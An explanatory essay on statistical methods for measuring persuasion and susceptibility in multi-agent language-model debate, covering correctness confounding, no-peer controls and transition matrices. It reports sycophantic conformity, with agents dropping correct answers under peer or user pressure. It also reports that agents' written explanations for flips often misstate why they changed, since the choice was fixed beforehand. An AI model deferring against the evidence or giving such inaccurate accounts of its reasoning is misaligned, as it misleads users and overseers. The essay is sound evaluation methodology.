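# How to control for initial correctness when measuring influence in free multi-agent debate

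## Why a more accurate model looks more persuasive

In multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, answer the same question, read what the others wrote, and then answer again. Developers use it hoping that the agents will catch one another's mistakes. The transcripts are also useful for studying how models influence each other, because they show which agents changed their answers and whose answers they switched to.

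When a large model and a small one disagree and the small one adopts the large one's answer, the large model's accuracy may explain the change as well as its persuasiveness. Large models are right more often, and the reasoning behind a correct answer is more likely to survive a check. Counting who changed whose mind doesn't separate accuracy from persuasiveness, so a model can have the highest count without being any better at persuading than the models ranked below it.

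### How a free debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the format that much of the later work follows. It goes like this:

1. In round 0 every agent answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. This is its starting answer.
2. The program running the debate copies each agent's response, reasoning included, into the prompts of the other agents.
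3. Each agent answers again in light of what it has just read.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues mostly ran two rounds of debate with three agents, all copies of one ChatGPT model. Their follow-up prompt showed an agent the other solutions and asked for an updated response. The copies usually converged on a single answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) formalises this procedure and makes the closing majority vote explicit.

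In a "free" debate, each agent argues for the answer it reached itself instead of an assigned one. A flip is a change in an agent's answer from before a round to after it, and an adoption is a flip to an answer some peer had given.

In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), the agents update in parallel, each reacting to the previous round's responses. This matters for counting influence because every agent is both a sender (its message gets read) and a receiver (it reads and answers again) in the same round. Two agents that disagree will therefore sometimes swap answers.

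### Nobody assigns the answers

To measure persuasive power cleanly, a researcher would randomly assign which agent defends the correct answer. In a free debate, the agents pick their own answers, and better models pick correct ones more often. The data are therefore observational, and correctness is a confounder because it is correlated with the sender's identity and also affects whether the receiver gives way.

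The differences in accuracy can be very large. Wynn and colleagues mixed three models whose solo accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 82.6% (GPT-4o-mini), 55.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 34.0% (Mistral-7B). The questions that GPT-4o-mini gets right and Mistral-7B gets wrong must outnumber the reverse by 48.6 in every hundred, because the questions both get right cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Debates between copies of one model mostly avoid this problem, since no copy is more accurate than another.

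Transcripts have other confounders besides correctness. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) point out that a transcript alone cannot establish when a peer changed an agent's decision, or what in the message changed it. An agent may change its answer merely because it got another turn, so they also ran each debate with the peers' responses removed.

One way to control for accuracy is to assign the answers. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), the persuader always argues for a false answer and is scored by how often the listener accepts it. A more accurate model therefore can't score higher just by being right more often. But persuading someone of an assigned answer may be a different skill from persuading in a free debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models persuade better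 when they defend what they already believed, as every agent does at the start of a free debate, so a ranking from assigned debates might not hold in free ones.

### The same rule, two very different scores

The simplest measure of influence is the sender's crude influence. This is the share of cases in which the receiver adopts the sender's answer, out of all cases in which the two start from different answers. It does not adjust for who was right.

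Suppose a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly and a weak one 50%, independently of each other. Over 1,000 questions, both are right on 400, only the strong model is right on 400, only the weak model is right on 100, and both are wrong on 100. If they give different wrong answers on half of the 100 questions they both get wrong, they disagree on 550 questions (400 + 100 + 50).

Now give both models exactly the same rule for responding to a peer:

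- A receiver that is wrong adopts a correct answer 60% of the time.
- A receiver that is right adopts a wrong answer 20% of the time.
- A receiver that is wrong adopts a different wrong answer 30% of the time.

The rule does not depend on which model is speaking, so the two models are, by construction, equally persuasive and equally easy to persuade.

The weak model adopts the strong model's answer in 240 of the 400 cases where only the strong model is right, 20 of the 100 where only the weak model is right, and 15 of the 50 where both are wrong. That is 275 of 550 cases, so the strong model's crude influence is 50%. The strong model adopts the weak model's answer in 80 of the 400, 60 of the 100 and 15 of the 50. That is 155 of 550, so the weak model's crude influence is 28%. The strong model therefore looks far more persuasive when the two are ranked by crude influence.

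The gap disappears once each starting state gets its own row:

| Starting state | Strong model sends, weak receives | Weak model sends, strong receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sender right, receiver wrong | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Sender wrong, receiver right | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Both wrong, different answers | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All disagreements | 275 of 550 (50%) | 155 of 550 (28%) |

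The two models tie in every row except the total. The totals differ because the models have different mixes of cases. The strong model has the correct answer in 400 of its 550 disagreements, while the weak model has it in only 100.

There is a simple formula for the size of the illusion. Write $a_S$ and $a_W$ for the two accuracies, $D$ for the share of questions on which the models disagree, $c$ for the rate at which wrong receivers adopt correct answers, and $h$ for the rate at which correct receivers adopt wrong ones. When both models follow the same rule,

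$$\text{crude gap} = \frac{a_S - a_W}{D} \times (c - h)$$

In the example, the gap is (0.30 / 0.55) × (0.60 − 0.20), or about 22 percentage points. The formula holds whether or not the two models are right independently of each other. Cases where both are wrong add the same amount in each direction, so they cancel in the numerator. The gap depends on one model being more accurate and on receivers giving way more readily to correct answers than to wrong ones. If $c$ and $h$ were equal, the gap would be zero regardless of the difference in accuracy.

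Receivers can't see which answer is correct, but they presumably pick up on things that go along with correctness, such as a derivation that checks out. That would explain why $c$ is higher than $h$. Their own confidence probably matters too. Du and colleagues found it very difficult to talk an agent out of a fact on which many copies of the same model already agreed.

Two studies support this. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in groups of five GPT-4o agents, adjusting for how many peers backed the receiver's starting answer. Wrong receivers with at least one correct peer adopted a correct answer 40.42% of the time, while correct receivers adopted a wrong one 32.09% of the time. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), which studies how models respond when a user disputes their answer, also found a higher rate of switching from wrong to correct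 answers than from correct to wrong ones, for every model and type of rebuttal tested.

The 40-point difference in the example is rather large. Hao and colleagues measured a difference of 8 points, which would make the illusory gap about 4.5 points instead of 22 at the same accuracies and disagreement rate. Their figures come from one model talking to copies of itself, so the 8 points won't necessarily hold for other models. The size of the distortion depends on the receivers as well as on the difference in accuracy, so an analyst can't guess it in advance.

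The distortion can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the weak model in the example were the better persuader, with adoption rates as sender 10 points higher in every row, at 70%, 30% and 40%. Its crude influence would rise to 210 out of 550, or 38%, but the strong model would still score 50%. This is Simpson's paradox, where a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total.

### What persuasiveness and susceptibility mean

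Persuasiveness, unlike crude influence, is a sender's effect on adoption when the analyst holds fixed who was right, which receiver was reading, and the support for each answer (the number of peers holding it). Susceptibility is a receiver's tendency to adopt its peers' answers when the analyst holds correctness, support and the sender fixed. The example needs both terms because the crude count wrongly makes the weak model look unpersuasive as a sender and, since the model gives up its answer in 50% of disagreements, gullible as a receiver.

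In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) define a model's persuasiveness as its average influence score when it is the sender, and its susceptibility as the average score when it is the receiver. They deliberately calculate these scores without using the correct answers. Their method is much more careful than a raw count, because it repeats each item ten times and gives equal weight to each combination of starting labels. But a high persuasiveness score could still partly reflect a model that is right more often.

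*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) had two reasoning models debate yes/no questions about cause and effect, taking turns rather than following the parallel format described above. Qwen3 started out right on 84.16% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 78.03%. DeepSeek-R1 gave way more often, and the paper concludes that Qwen3 seems "better at both reasoning and persuasion". That may well be true. But when two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, and it is more likely to be the more accurate model. Two equally persuasive models would therefore also produce this pattern, provided that correct answers are easier to accept.

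### Three questions behind "who is more influential?"

Crude influence is a good measure for an analyst who only wants to know whose answers spread. It also suits someone choosing a team, because the team gets a model's full effect, including the part due to its accuracy. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) reports a closely related measure, the share of initial disagreements that end on the strong model's answer.

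Someone choosing a team should still look at how the spread of answers affects accuracy. Suppose that in the example agents who agree keep their answers, and neither model comes up with a new one. After one round, the weak model has gained 240 correct answers and lost 20, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 72%. The strong model has gained 60 and lost 80, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If the team used the strong model's answer, the debate did slight harm, even though the weak model adopted the strong model's answers far more often than the reverse. These figures also depend on the question set. On a set where the two models were equally accurate, the crude gap would vanish with no change in how either model behaves.

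Persuasiveness is how readily a model's answers spread at equal correctness, and it matters for predicting how errors spread. When only one model is right, it adopts the other's wrong answer 20% of the time, and this rate is the same for both models. Using the strong model's crude influence of 50% as a forecast would overstate how often its mistakes replace the weak model's correct answers. The weak model causes more errors in total, with 80 correct answers lost to it per 1,000 questions against 20 lost to the strong model, because it is wrong more often when its partner is right. To forecast errors, an analyst therefore needs the adoption rate for wrong answers and the number of chances each model has to pass one on, neither of which can be read from crude influence.

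Senders may differ in how persuasive their errors are. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which follows a false fact through three-agent debates, reports results consistent with GPT-OSS's wording being more persuasive to every receiving model. Because the claim is false whichever model words it, one sender being right more often can't explain such a difference.

The most demanding question is which model's answers spread more when correctness and quality of argument are both equal. This tests for rhetorical power, which is a model's ability to persuade through tone, confidence or reputation, beyond the reasons it gives. It matters to anyone worried that a fluent model could talk others into things. For most other purposes it is the wrong question, because giving better reasons is a legitimate way to persuade, and holding quality fixed removes that advantage.

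The evidence that argument quality needs separate treatment is suggestive. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers and explanations of two models on a sarcasm-detection task, so that each model saw its own reasoning presented as a peer's. Both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS-20B's text, whether it was presented as their own or as the peer's, so the advantage seems to come from the text rather than the agent presenting it. But the answers were swapped along with the explanations, and the scores ignore which answer was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the text had more influence because it was better argued or because its answer was right. Higher-quality arguments also aren't always more persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, arguments that went against a model's prior beliefs were less persuasive but tended to get higher ratings for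 quality.

The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debates show why the last two questions can have different answers for the same pair of models. DeepSeek-R1's debate replies had a median length of 249 characters, compared with 739 for Qwen3, and some were little more than "yes" or "no". Vamosi suspects that these short replies made DeepSeek-R1 less convincing even when it was right. If so, Qwen3 would be more persuasive at equal correctness, but perhaps only because it wrote down its reasons.

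## Recording starting answers and measuring change without peers

Sorting cases by starting state works only if the analyst knows what each agent answered before it read its peers' responses and which later changes the peers caused. Both are hard to establish because models often change their answers when asked the same question again.

### Recording the starting answer

Each agent's starting answer should come from a blind round 0, with nothing from peers in the prompt. Hao and colleagues also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

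Each response should end with the answer in a fixed format so that a program can extract it. If the program finds no answer, the analyst should record it as missing, not wrong. Otherwise an agent that was cut off in round 0 and finished its working in round 1 will look as if a peer corrected it. Batra and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B was cut off before its final answer in 28–50% of responses under a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which an earlier debate protocol used. Some first answers were still unreadable after they raised the limit to 2,048, and counting those as wrong made debate look about three points more accurate than a simple vote on the starting answers. On questions where every answer was readable, the gain was 0.5 to 1.2 points.

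Leaving out missing answers can also distort the results if they are more common in one condition than in another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied how models respond when a user disputes their answers. They left out invalid replies, but where these were unevenly spread, they also checked that the main effects would keep the same sign if every invalid reply were counted as the same outcome.

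The simplest layout for the data is one row per agent, question and round. Here is an invented question whose correct answer is C:

| Agent | Round | Answer before | Peers' answers before | Answer after reading peers | Answer after a second turn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C | B, B | B | C |
| 2 | 1 | B | C, B | C | C |
| 3 | 1 | B | C, B | B | D |

The columns before the last one show that agent 1 made a harmful flip, agent 2 made a corrective flip, and agent 3 didn't move. The last column shows that agent 2 would have reached C by itself, so its flip is weak evidence that agent 1 persuaded it. It also shows that agent 3 flipped when it was alone, though it didn't when it could see that a peer agreed with it.

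Each row also needs a question number, because agents answering the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Both Hao and Batra calculate their margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of single rows.

In later rounds, an agent should state its current answer in the same response as its argument. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) does this in debates about opinion questions. Asking for the answer afterwards would give the agent one more chance to change it.

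### Later rounds and sequential debates

From round 2 onwards, the answer an agent holds before each round is already a product of the debate. An agent may be right at the start of round 2 because a sender convinced it in round 1. Controlling for that answer then removes part of the influence the analyst wanted to measure.

The agents that still disagree in round 2 are also a selected group. Suppose 100 receivers start out disagreeing with a sender. Half of them adopt its answer 80% of the time in any round, and the other half 20% of the time. In round 1 the sender wins over 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, an adoption rate of 50%. That leaves 10 easily persuaded receivers and 40 stubborn ones. In round 2 the sender wins over 8 of each, or 32% of those remaining. The adoption rate falls because more of the remaining receivers are stubborn, even though the sender is as persuasive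 as before.

Pooling the rounds therefore produces a number that depends on how long the debate ran. In Batra's twelve-round debates, between 70% and 90% of groups, depending on the model, made no further changes after the first round. Each extra round adds rows with almost no flips, which lowers the pooled flip rate. Wynn and colleagues plot the chance of a harmful flip against the number of agents that agree with the receiver, averaged across all rounds. The plot describes the debates well enough, but it combines blind starting answers with answers that peers had already influenced.

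The change from round 0 to round 1 is the cleanest measure of persuasiveness. The change from round 0 to the last round is useful for measuring the total effect of the debate.

In sequential debates, where agents speak one after another, only the first speaker gives its first answer without seeing any other agent's. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked every model each question on its own. They measured influence on the roughly 45% of questions where the strong and weak models' standalone answers differed and the debate ended on one of those two answers. The debate ended on the strong model's answer in 79.84% of these cases when that model spoke first and in 58.83% when it spoke last.

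Using each agent's first contribution to the debate instead would hide much of this influence, because a second speaker who had already given way to the first would appear to have agreed all along. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with 40% when GPT did. The Claude-first transcripts would therefore contain few visible disagreements to analyse.

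Standalone answers should come from the same prompt the agent gets in the debate, without the other agents' messages. Xu gave some agents personality instructions and collected a separate set of standalone answers for each personality.

### One answer is a noisy record

A blind answer is only one sample of what a model might say. Hao asked GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, three times with the same blind prompt. The answers disagreed in 22.4% of pairs, and 62 of the questions received at least two different answers.

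Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero doesn't fully solve this. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature 0, about 24% of exact repeats gave distinct outputs with GPT-4o-mini, and about 9% with Llama-3.1-8B. These figures count any difference in wording, so the share of different final answers is presumably lower. At higher temperatures, small variations in token probabilities between runs also matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these variations are significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but negligible for those near 0 or 1. The noise is therefore probably worst on questions where the model's probability is split between answers. Those are also the questions on which agents tend to disagree, and so the ones that an influence analysis uses.

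Noise in the starting answers can create flips that look like learning. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 70% of the time on each of 100 questions. In round 0 it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. It then answers all 100 again, with no memory of its first answers and no peers. Of the 30 wrong answers, 21 become correct, and of the 70 correct answers, 21 become wrong. The correction rate is 70% and the harm rate is 30%, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

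Huang and Zhang call this baseline a memoryless redraw. Real agents usually see their previous answer, which makes them less likely to change it. On moral questions, all the models they tested flipped far less often than they would under a memoryless redraw. But when a model started from an answer it gave only in a minority of its own samples, one line of pushback from a user made it more likely to return to its usual answer. The rate of return rose by 32.5 to 76.8 points in nine of ten models, and the content of the line made almost no difference. Huang and Zhang conclude that flips from such answers mostly measure a return to the model's own distribution of answers, not deference to the user.

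If the same thing happens in debates, a peer's message could lead an agent back to the answer it normally gives. When the peer gave that answer too, the agent will appear to have adopted it from the peer. This matters when comparing strong and weak models because a strong model's usual answer is correct on most questions. Many of its wrong starting answers will therefore be chance departures from its usual answer that almost any challenge would undo, so the model may look unusually open to good arguments.

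The remedy is to sample the starting answer more than once. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six frontier models choose a word to fill a blank in a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked a particular word. They then subtracted the share of solo trials in which the model picked that word from the share of group trials in which it did, and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

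When the group picked a word that the model had sometimes produced by itself, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 22 points with one peer and by 49 points with ten. The share barely moved when the group's word was far in meaning from the model's favourite. The peers were invented and gave no reasons, so the figures won't carry over to debates. Still, they suggest that peers mostly move a model between answers it already gives some of the time, which a single starting answer can't reveal.

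Drawing a hundred samples per question is expensive, and the margin of error on one question's shift can still be about 14 points. For a large set of questions, a handful of samples each is more realistic. The analyst can then record how often the agent gave each answer instead of labelling the agent right or wrong. But a few matching samples don't prove that the agent is certain. An agent that gives an answer only 37% of the time will still give it in three out of three samples about 5% of the time.

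### The no-peer control

The no-peer control gives each agent a second turn with the same prompt as in the debate, but without the peers' messages. This measures how often agents flip their answers without peer influence.

The control prompt's wording has to match the debate prompt closely. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, Hao showed GPT-4o its previous answer without its reasoning. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. An analyst who told agents to reconsider in the debate but only to answer again in the control would attribute to peers about 8 percentage points of answer changes that the instruction caused.

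Hao's main experiment is the most detailed use of this control so far. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and disagreed with each other on 1,048 of them. Eight of these had no records for the next round, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three conditions:

- **No peers:** the agent saw only its own previous answer.
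- **Peer answers:** it also saw the other four agents' answers.
- **Peer answers with reasoning:** it saw the answers and the reasoning behind them.

The three conditions ran in parallel from the same round-0 answer, and their prompts ended with the same instruction to reconsider. Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of pairs with no peers, 46.9% with peer answers, and 50.6% with peer answers and reasoning. So most of the rate of change that a raw transcript would show also occurs without peers.

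Hao then sorted the pairs by their pattern across the three conditions:

| Category | What the agent did | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changed its answer with no peers | 1,923 |
| Strict conformity | Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing the peers' answers | 960 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's after reading the reasoning | 487 |
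| Other | Any other pattern of change | 143 |
| Stable | Kept its answer in all three conditions | 1,687 |

Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable with no peers, 960 (29.3%) were cases of strict conformity. These consisted of 295 harmful flips, 349 corrective flips and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another.

The flips with no peers also went in every direction, with 452 harmful, 727 corrective and 744 from wrong to wrong. Corrective flips outnumbered harmful ones because most starting answers were wrong. Only 1,918 of the 5,200 (36.88%) were correct. The no-peer harm rate is therefore 452 out of 1,918, or 23.6%, which is almost the same as the no-peer correction rate of 727 out of 3,282, or 22.2%.

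This still raised individual accuracy from 36.88% to 42.17% without any peers. With full reasoning from peers, accuracy reached 45.87%, so more than half of the improvement over round 0 also occurred in the control. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether agents reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong.

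An analyst can't apply these baseline rates to other models. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers with no peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. These rates come from somewhat different questions, since each model's copies disagreed on a different set, but a gap that large would obscure most differences in persuasiveness. In a comparison of raw flip rates, Qwen3-Plus would look very easy to influence, even though many of its changes would happen without peers.

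### What the control leaves in

The control removes the effect of having another turn. It doesn't show that whatever remains is persuasion.

Agents may copy an answer because it appears in the prompt, whoever it came from. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six open-weight models to answer again and found that 10.3% of initially correct answers became wrong. When the prompt also repeated a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, 66.5% became wrong. An analyst measuring social pressure would subtract the second rate. The first is the right baseline for measuring how far a sender's answers spread, because the effect of repetition is then part of the sender's influence.

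Disagreement can also make an agent check its work. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its replies in the control. Under most of the polite challenges, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and most of the replies with working ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without showing any working, and under a stated opinion it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A no-peer control wouldn't separate flips caused by rechecking from flips caused by giving way, because no one disagrees with the agent in that control. A message that says only that another agent disagrees, without naming its answer, would help separate them.

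In Hao's condition with reasoning, agents saw their peers' reasoning but only the answer from their own earlier response. An agent that could reread its own argument might be less likely to change its answer, so the extra adoptions in that condition may overstate how many would occur in debates where agents keep their full history.

### When the new answer is already settled

In Batra's version of the control, called reflection, agents do keep their own previous response. Three copies of a model take as many turns as in a debate but don't see each other's messages. Batra ran this control with three open-weight models on 2,400 questions and reports the effects of debate as differences from reflection.

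They also used it to study when an agent's new answer becomes fixed. They took the responses in which an agent changed its answer, removed everything the agent had written in that response, and forced it to choose an option immediately. If the forced choice matched the agent's eventual answer, the change was fixed before the agent had written any reasoning.

| Model | Fixed before any reasoning, debate | Fixed before any reasoning, reflection |
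|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Replacing the agent's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length left the gap on Qwen3.5-9B about the same, so the length of the text doesn't explain it. The result is good evidence that flips in a debate aren't just the flips that reflection produces. It also means an agent's written explanation for changing its answer is a poor guide to why it changed, since in many cases the agent made the choice before writing the explanation.

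I would be cautious about reading the gap as a measure of persuasion, though.

In a debate, the agent sees a candidate answer in its peers' messages, while in reflection it has to find a new one by itself. Some of the gap between the two may come from having an answer to copy.

Compared with the reflection control, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on the same wrong answer by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.6 for Gemma-4-E4B and 7.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the control, an analyst might have attributed these shared errors to hard questions, or to agents settling on a wrong answer as they think for longer.

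### Filtering or subtracting

Researchers can use a no-peer control in two ways. Filtering keeps only the pairs that were stable in the control and counts how many of them adopt a peer's answer. Subtracting keeps every pair and subtracts the flip rate in the control from the flip rate in the debate. On Hao's data, filtering gives an adoption rate of 29.3% when agents see peer answers, while subtracting gives a 9.9-point increase in the flip rate.

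Filtering on one control run can't reliably identify which agents are stable. Suppose there are 200 pairs and peers have no influence. In 100 pairs, the agent never changes its answer. In the other 100, it flips at random half the time, always to an answer that some peer happens to hold. Filtering removes the 50 unstable pairs that flip in the control run and keeps the other 50. In the debate, 25 of those 50 flip by chance. The analyst therefore counts 25 adoptions among 150 "stable" pairs and reports a conformity rate of 17%, when the true effect is zero. Subtracting the control flip rate from the debate flip rate correctly gives zero, because 25% of all pairs flip in each condition.

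The filter can also miss real influence, because it discards every agent that happened to flip in the control, including any that a peer would have persuaded. Hao acknowledges this limitation. Repeating the control several times would reduce both errors.

Filtering also changes the mix of right and wrong starting answers, which the analysis is trying to hold fixed. In Hao's data, the filter keeps 76% of the initially correct pairs but only 55% of the initially wrong ones, partly because a wrong agent can flip to another wrong answer as well as to the right one. This raises the share of correct starting answers from 37% to 45%. The problem is worse across models, since the filter keeps 88% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pairs and 26% of Qwen3-Plus's. Comparing the two models' adoption rates would mean comparing nearly all of one model's answers with the most settled quarter of the other's.

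Subtracting the flip rate without peers from the flip rate with peers lets opposite effects cancel. The 9.9-point difference combines 1,094 pairs in which the agent flipped only when it saw peer answers with 581 in which it flipped only when it didn't. Some of the 581 are due to chance, but in others the peer answers may have kept the agent from changing its own. The second group is larger for Qwen3-Plus, which flipped in 74.1% of pairs alone and 47.8% with peer answers. Subtracting therefore gives a peer effect of minus 26 points, even though some Qwen3-Plus agents did adopt their peers' answers.

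It is better to subtract a separate no-peer baseline for each starting state and each destination. This baseline is how often the receiver would have ended up on the sender's answer without reading it. In the earlier example, wrong receivers adopt correct answers 60% of the time and correct receivers adopt wrong ones 20% of the time. Suppose that, alone, 22% of wrong receivers move to the correct answer and 24% of correct receivers move to a wrong one. If there are four options and the moves to wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, 8% of correct receivers would choose the sender's answer without reading it. The peer effect is then 38 percentage points for correct answers (60 − 22) and 12 percentage points for wrong ones (20 − 8).

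In that example, the control shrinks the crude gap between the two models from 22 points to about 14, or (0.30 / 0.55) × (0.38 − 0.12), but still makes one look more persuasive than the other. It doesn't remove the difference in accuracy, so an analyst also needs the separate rows for who was right.

For most purposes, the main estimate should come from subtracting by starting state and destination. Filtering works better as a supplementary check, ideally with several control runs per agent.

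### Transcripts without a control run

Many transcripts come with no control. If the starting answers and prompts were saved and the model is still available, the analyst can often run a control afterwards by replaying each agent's second turn without the peers' messages. The replay has to use the same model version and settings as the original debate. Huang and Zhang built their whole study from such replays.

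If that isn't possible, the transcript still supports descriptive claims, such as how often agents flipped, in which direction, and how often they ended up with a peer's answer. Wynn's counts of harmful flips show that agents lost correct answers during debates, but not how many they would have lost without peers.

A low flip rate is more informative than a high one because, even without a control, it limits how often peers could have changed an agent's final option. A flip rate of 50% is too high to set a useful limit. Qian found that agents ended on the same option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee, so peers can't have moved agents to a different final option in more than about 8% of them.

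Counting only flips to answers that no peer had given badly underestimates the background rate, even though those flips can't be adoptions. When Hao's agents read their peers' reasoning, only 38 of roughly 2,600 flips ended on such an answer, yet the same agents changed their answers in 37% of pairs when they were alone.

Comparisons between senders are more reliable than absolute rates. If the same receiver reads two senders on similar questions, with the same starting state, its tendency to change its answer without peer influence affects both senders' scores and largely cancels out in the difference. This assumes that the receiver was about equally likely to switch to either sender's answer on its own, which can't be confirmed from a transcript with only one starting answer per agent.

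## Building and reading the transition matrix

Once the starting answers are recorded, the analyst can build the transition matrix, a two-by-two table that sorts answers by whether they were correct before the debate and whether they were correct afterwards. When a team's accuracy stays the same, the matrix shows whether nobody changed their answer or the debate corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

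### Shares and rates

Here is the matrix for the two invented models from the first example, which followed the same rule for giving way:

| Receiver | Starting answer | Ends correct | Ends wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Correct | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Weak model | Wrong | 240 | 260 | 500 |
| Strong model | Correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Strong model | Wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Harmful flips make up 2% of all the weak model's answers and 8% of the strong model's. The harm rate is the share of initially correct answers that flip to incorrect, which is 4% for the weak model (20 of 500) and 10% for the strong one (80 of 800). The correction rates are 48% and 30%, respectively.

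Published tables use both shares and rates, which are easy to confuse. Shares are convenient for accounting because the corrective share minus the harmful share is the change in accuracy. But shares, unlike rates, depend heavily on starting accuracy, because a model that starts out right on nearly everything has many correct answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct.

Rates still don't measure susceptibility, because the matrix controls for the receiver's own earlier answer but not for the answers it reads from its peers. The strong model's harm rate is two and a half times the weak model's, although both follow the same rule. When the strong model is right, it reads a wrong answer from its partner half the time, compared with only 20% of the time for the weak model.

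### When a debate raises accuracy

Write $a$ for starting accuracy, $h$ for the harm rate and $b$ for the correction rate. The debate keeps a share $1-h$ of the correct answers and repairs a share $b$ of the wrong ones, so accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)b$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the change:

$$a' - a = (1-a)b - ah$$

Accuracy rises only if the first term is larger than the second, which means

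$$\frac{b}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. It is 1 for a model that starts at 50% accuracy, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The strong model in the example corrects wrong answers at three times the rate it loses correct ones, but its accuracy still falls from 80% to 78% because its break-even ratio is 4.

If $b$ and $h$ stayed constant from round to round, accuracy would stop moving once the two terms were equal. Setting the change to zero gives that level:

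$$a^* = \frac{b}{b+h}$$

This formula doesn't include the starting accuracy, so a model's accuracy would drift to the same level from any starting point. Each round would multiply the remaining gap to that level by $1-b-h$.

Research on self-correction, where a model reviews its own answers without peers, uses the same quantities. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defines a "confidence level", which is $1-h$, and a "critique score", which is $b$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the formula for $a^*$ from them in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated both rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy, and with Llama3-8B the rates stayed nearly constant. Accuracy also converged on the same level whether they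 set the starting accuracy to 0% or 100%.

In those experiments, the model saw only its own previous answer. An agent in a debate also sees its peers' answers, which change between rounds, so constant rates are much harder to justify for debate.

### Reworking a published matrix

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a matrix for MMLU. In the HCP-MAD system, two different models answer first, and the system stops if they agree. If they disagree, they debate, and if that doesn't settle the question, five more agents vote. The paper compares this system with standard debate and with self-consistency, in which one model answers several times without discussion and the most common answer is chosen.

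The first four rows below are the published shares of all answers. The rest follow from them.

| | Standard debate | Self-consistency | HCP-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stays correct | 66.81% | 76.42% | 79.92% |
| Correct, becomes wrong | 14.85% | 1.75% | 1.13% |
| Wrong, becomes correct | 6.11% | 3.93% | 6.38% |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 12.23% | 17.90% | 12.57% |
| Starting accuracy | 81.66% | 78.17% | 81.05% |
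| Final accuracy | 72.92% | 80.35% | 86.30% |
| Harm rate | 18.2% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Correction rate | 33.3% | 18.0% | 33.7% |

Standard debate was more likely to repair a wrong answer than to ruin a correct one, repairing a third of the initially wrong answers and ruining 18% of the initially correct ones. Accuracy still fell because correct answers initially outnumbered wrong ones by more than four to one, so ruined answers made up 14.85% of all answers and repaired ones only 6.11%. To break even at that starting accuracy, the repair rate would have to be 4.5 times the ruin rate, but it was 1.8 times.

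HCP-MAD's final accuracy is 13.4 points higher than standard debate's, almost entirely because its harm rate is lower. If standard debate had HCP-MAD's harm rate and nothing else changed, its final accuracy would rise from 72.9% to 86.6%. If it had HCP-MAD's correction rate instead, its accuracy would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

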